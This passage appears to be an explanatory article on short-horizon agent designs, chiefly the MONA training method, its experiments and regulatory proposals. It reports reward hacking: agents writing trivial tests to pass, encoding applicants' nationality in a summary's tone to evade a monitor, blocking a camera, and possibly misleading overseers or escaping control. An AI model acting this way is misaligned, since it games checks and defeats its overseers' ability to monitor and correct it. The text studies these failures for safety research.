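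Holtman gives three reasons why this may be safer. The agent will never work on new capabilities that would help it only after N steps, so the people who oversee it have fewer possible motives to consider when they interpret its actions. A mistake in the reward function about the far future has no immediate effect on safety. And if the agent got into an all-out fight with people, they could exploit its short-sightedness, which Holtman calls a weakness in the agent but counts as a benefit.

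Some risks that Holtman discusses for other designs apply here too. The agent's predictions may be wrong, so that a plan that is harmless in simulation does damage in reality, and random exploration can lead to harmful actions. An agent might also build a second agent to help it. Holtman points out that this helper is unlikely to contain the first agent's safety mechanisms, because including them would not help the first agent earn reward. Similarly, a short-horizon agent whose helper is useful within N steps has no reason to give the helper a short horizon. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved and recommends several redundant safeguards. For example, a designer could combine the short horizon with a stop button and a terminal for correcting the reward function.

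### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Holtman's agent ignores distant benefits as well as distant temptations, so it is poorly suited to work whose results come late. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get such work done while keeping the short horizon. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a developer adjusts an agent so that rewarded actions become more likely.

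Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. MONA credits an action a in state s only with

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgment of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model, and makes this judgment without seeing how the action turns out.

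As with reward shaping, someone other than the agent supplies the foresight, and the agent learns any mistakes in it. But the agent can still do well when the overseer's judgment is imperfect. If the approval equals the reward an expert would get from the next state onward, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. In their causal analysis, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if its action can affect its payoff through that variable, and under MONA an action's payoff doesn't depend on anything that happens later. The agent still has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

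Removing the incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent with a window of several steps can complete a longer hack if it makes the first moves by accident. Suppose the short-term shop agent happens to complete the first day of the takeover. The next three days of the takeover would yield 0, 0 and 20, which is more than the 15 from going back to work, so the agent continues. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, which seems right as long as the first moves are unlikely to happen by chance.

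### What happened in the experiments

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was instructed to program badly so that training had something to improve. Another model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on tests it hadn't written. Both agents were trained with the same reward function. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the success of the code.

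The second test used invented loan applications. The agent first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

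The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The other agent scored higher while almost never triggering the monitor that penalised references to nationality. It had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone to make its decision. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The monitor made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone.

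The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The researchers varied the window, which is the number of steps that training took into account. The one-step MONA agent did the job as intended, but agents with long enough windows learned to block the camera. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer window to do the job well, but at least one window length still gave good performance without hacking. MONA also retrained an agent that initially always blocked the camera.

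These results support the claim that MONA can prevent hacks that ordinary training teaches. They are weaker evidence about realistic agents, since the two language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the grid the researchers computed approval from a policy they already knew was good. A fourth test, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

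MONA has drawbacks even when it works. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to get less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. It would struggle to produce anything like move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took that move for a blunder, and no overseer would have approved it in advance. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

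### How much the overseer may know about outcomes

Approval works as a safeguard only as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent achieves. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through the summary's tone, so the hack returned even though the agent's training was still short-sighted.

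Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | It excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | It excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
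| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the judgment | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and approve it |
| The overseer finishes the task and approves according to the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | It prevents only hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | It is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

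The main language-model experiments used the second method. How far a developer can safely move down the list is an open question. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this question by reproducing the grid experiment and extending it to learned approval. A learned approver is more practical than a perfect one, but if its training data contain the results of hacks, its approval could unintentionally come to depend on outcomes again.

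### Does a short-horizon agent need a model of the world?

A developer might hope that an agent built for short tasks would also lack the knowledge to carry out long ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something related. They consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

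√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If it can handle 101 sub-goals, the observer can estimate P to within 0.1. If it can handle only two, the bound on the error is 1, which any estimate between 0 and 1 would meet.

The observer gets the estimate by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent might succeed if a lever opens a door at most 30 times in 100 tries, or if it does so more than 30 times. The agent's first action shows which way it is pursuing, and a competent agent usually pursues the likelier one. The observer can narrow down how often the lever works by changing the threshold of 30.

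Richens and colleagues prove a different result for agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability. If it pulls the left lever, for example, it may be choosing the better of two good levers or of two bad ones.

This implies that such an agent doesn't need a world model, but it could still have one. A language model may learn a great deal about the world from text before anyone trains it to act one step at a time. The theorem about short-sighted agents covers only goals for the next step, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a horizon of twenty steps. The theorem about longer goals shows that a world model can be recovered from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Finding a world model inside an agent therefore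 doesn't prove that it has long-term aims.

### Objections to short-term objectives

The main argument for restricting the objective to a short horizon is that many harmful plans involve acquiring money, access or influence first and benefiting later. An agent that gives no weight to the later benefit has less reason to acquire these resources. The designer also has less to specify, because the objective doesn't need to rank every possible distant future correctly.

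Approval can bring long-term aims back in. If the overseer believes that control of the payment system would help the shop and gives the first step an approval of 20, even a short-term agent will take that step. However, the agent now pursues only long-term plans whose steps the overseer can understand and approves of. This restricts the agent if the overseer is careful, but it doesn't help if the overseer wants the wrong thing or the agent can deceive the overseer. Copies of the agent could help the overseer by debating the merits of each step, provided they don't collude.

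Learned habits can also serve distant ends without any search. A squirrel can bury nuts without working out that winter is coming. Farquhar and colleagues accept that short-sighted training can produce behaviour that works over long periods, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph. They cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained this way might still learn to pursue goals of its own. MONA gives such goals no extra reward, and in the grid it removed an existing hacking habit. But that habit conflicted with the approval the agent received, and training has much less effect on a habit that looks harmless at every step.

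A third objection is that useful work needs long plans. MONA answers that people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have devised, so an overseer can guide an agent through a long project one step at a time. This works for a construction project whose stages an engineer can check, but less well for research, where the most valuable step may be one that no expert would have approved.

Competition makes the restriction harder to keep. If two companies sell agents and only one restricts its agent, customers will probably prefer the agent that gets better results. The programming experiment shows that the restricted agent could be the better one when the measure of success is flawed, but customers may see only the measured results, where the unrestricted agent looked better. In a field such as trading, where profits are easy to measure, the unrestricted agent may also be better at what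 the customer wants. A company that gives up those profits for safety has a reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals.

### A proposal to regulate long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed such a rule in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind might try to stop people from interfering with its goal, and that testing can't rule this out. The agent may recognise a safe test and behave well until it ends, while a test that gives it a real chance to escape control is dangerous. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed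 to build them.

The two shop agents show why a rule might cover design as well as behaviour. At the original budget, both would pass any behavioural test, although only one has a reason to take over when its budget grows. But the definition is harder to apply to a language-model agent trained partly on step-by-step approval and partly on the results of long tasks. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as "long-term" and "sufficiently capable".

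Lawmakers have not generally adopted the distinction. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, covers models based on how much computation was used to train them, regardless of how far ahead their objectives reach. Some researchers have gone further than the proposal and suggested avoiding agents altogether and building systems that only make predictions. Richens and colleagues cite a 2025 paper led by Yoshua Bengio, one of Cohen's co-authors, as one example.
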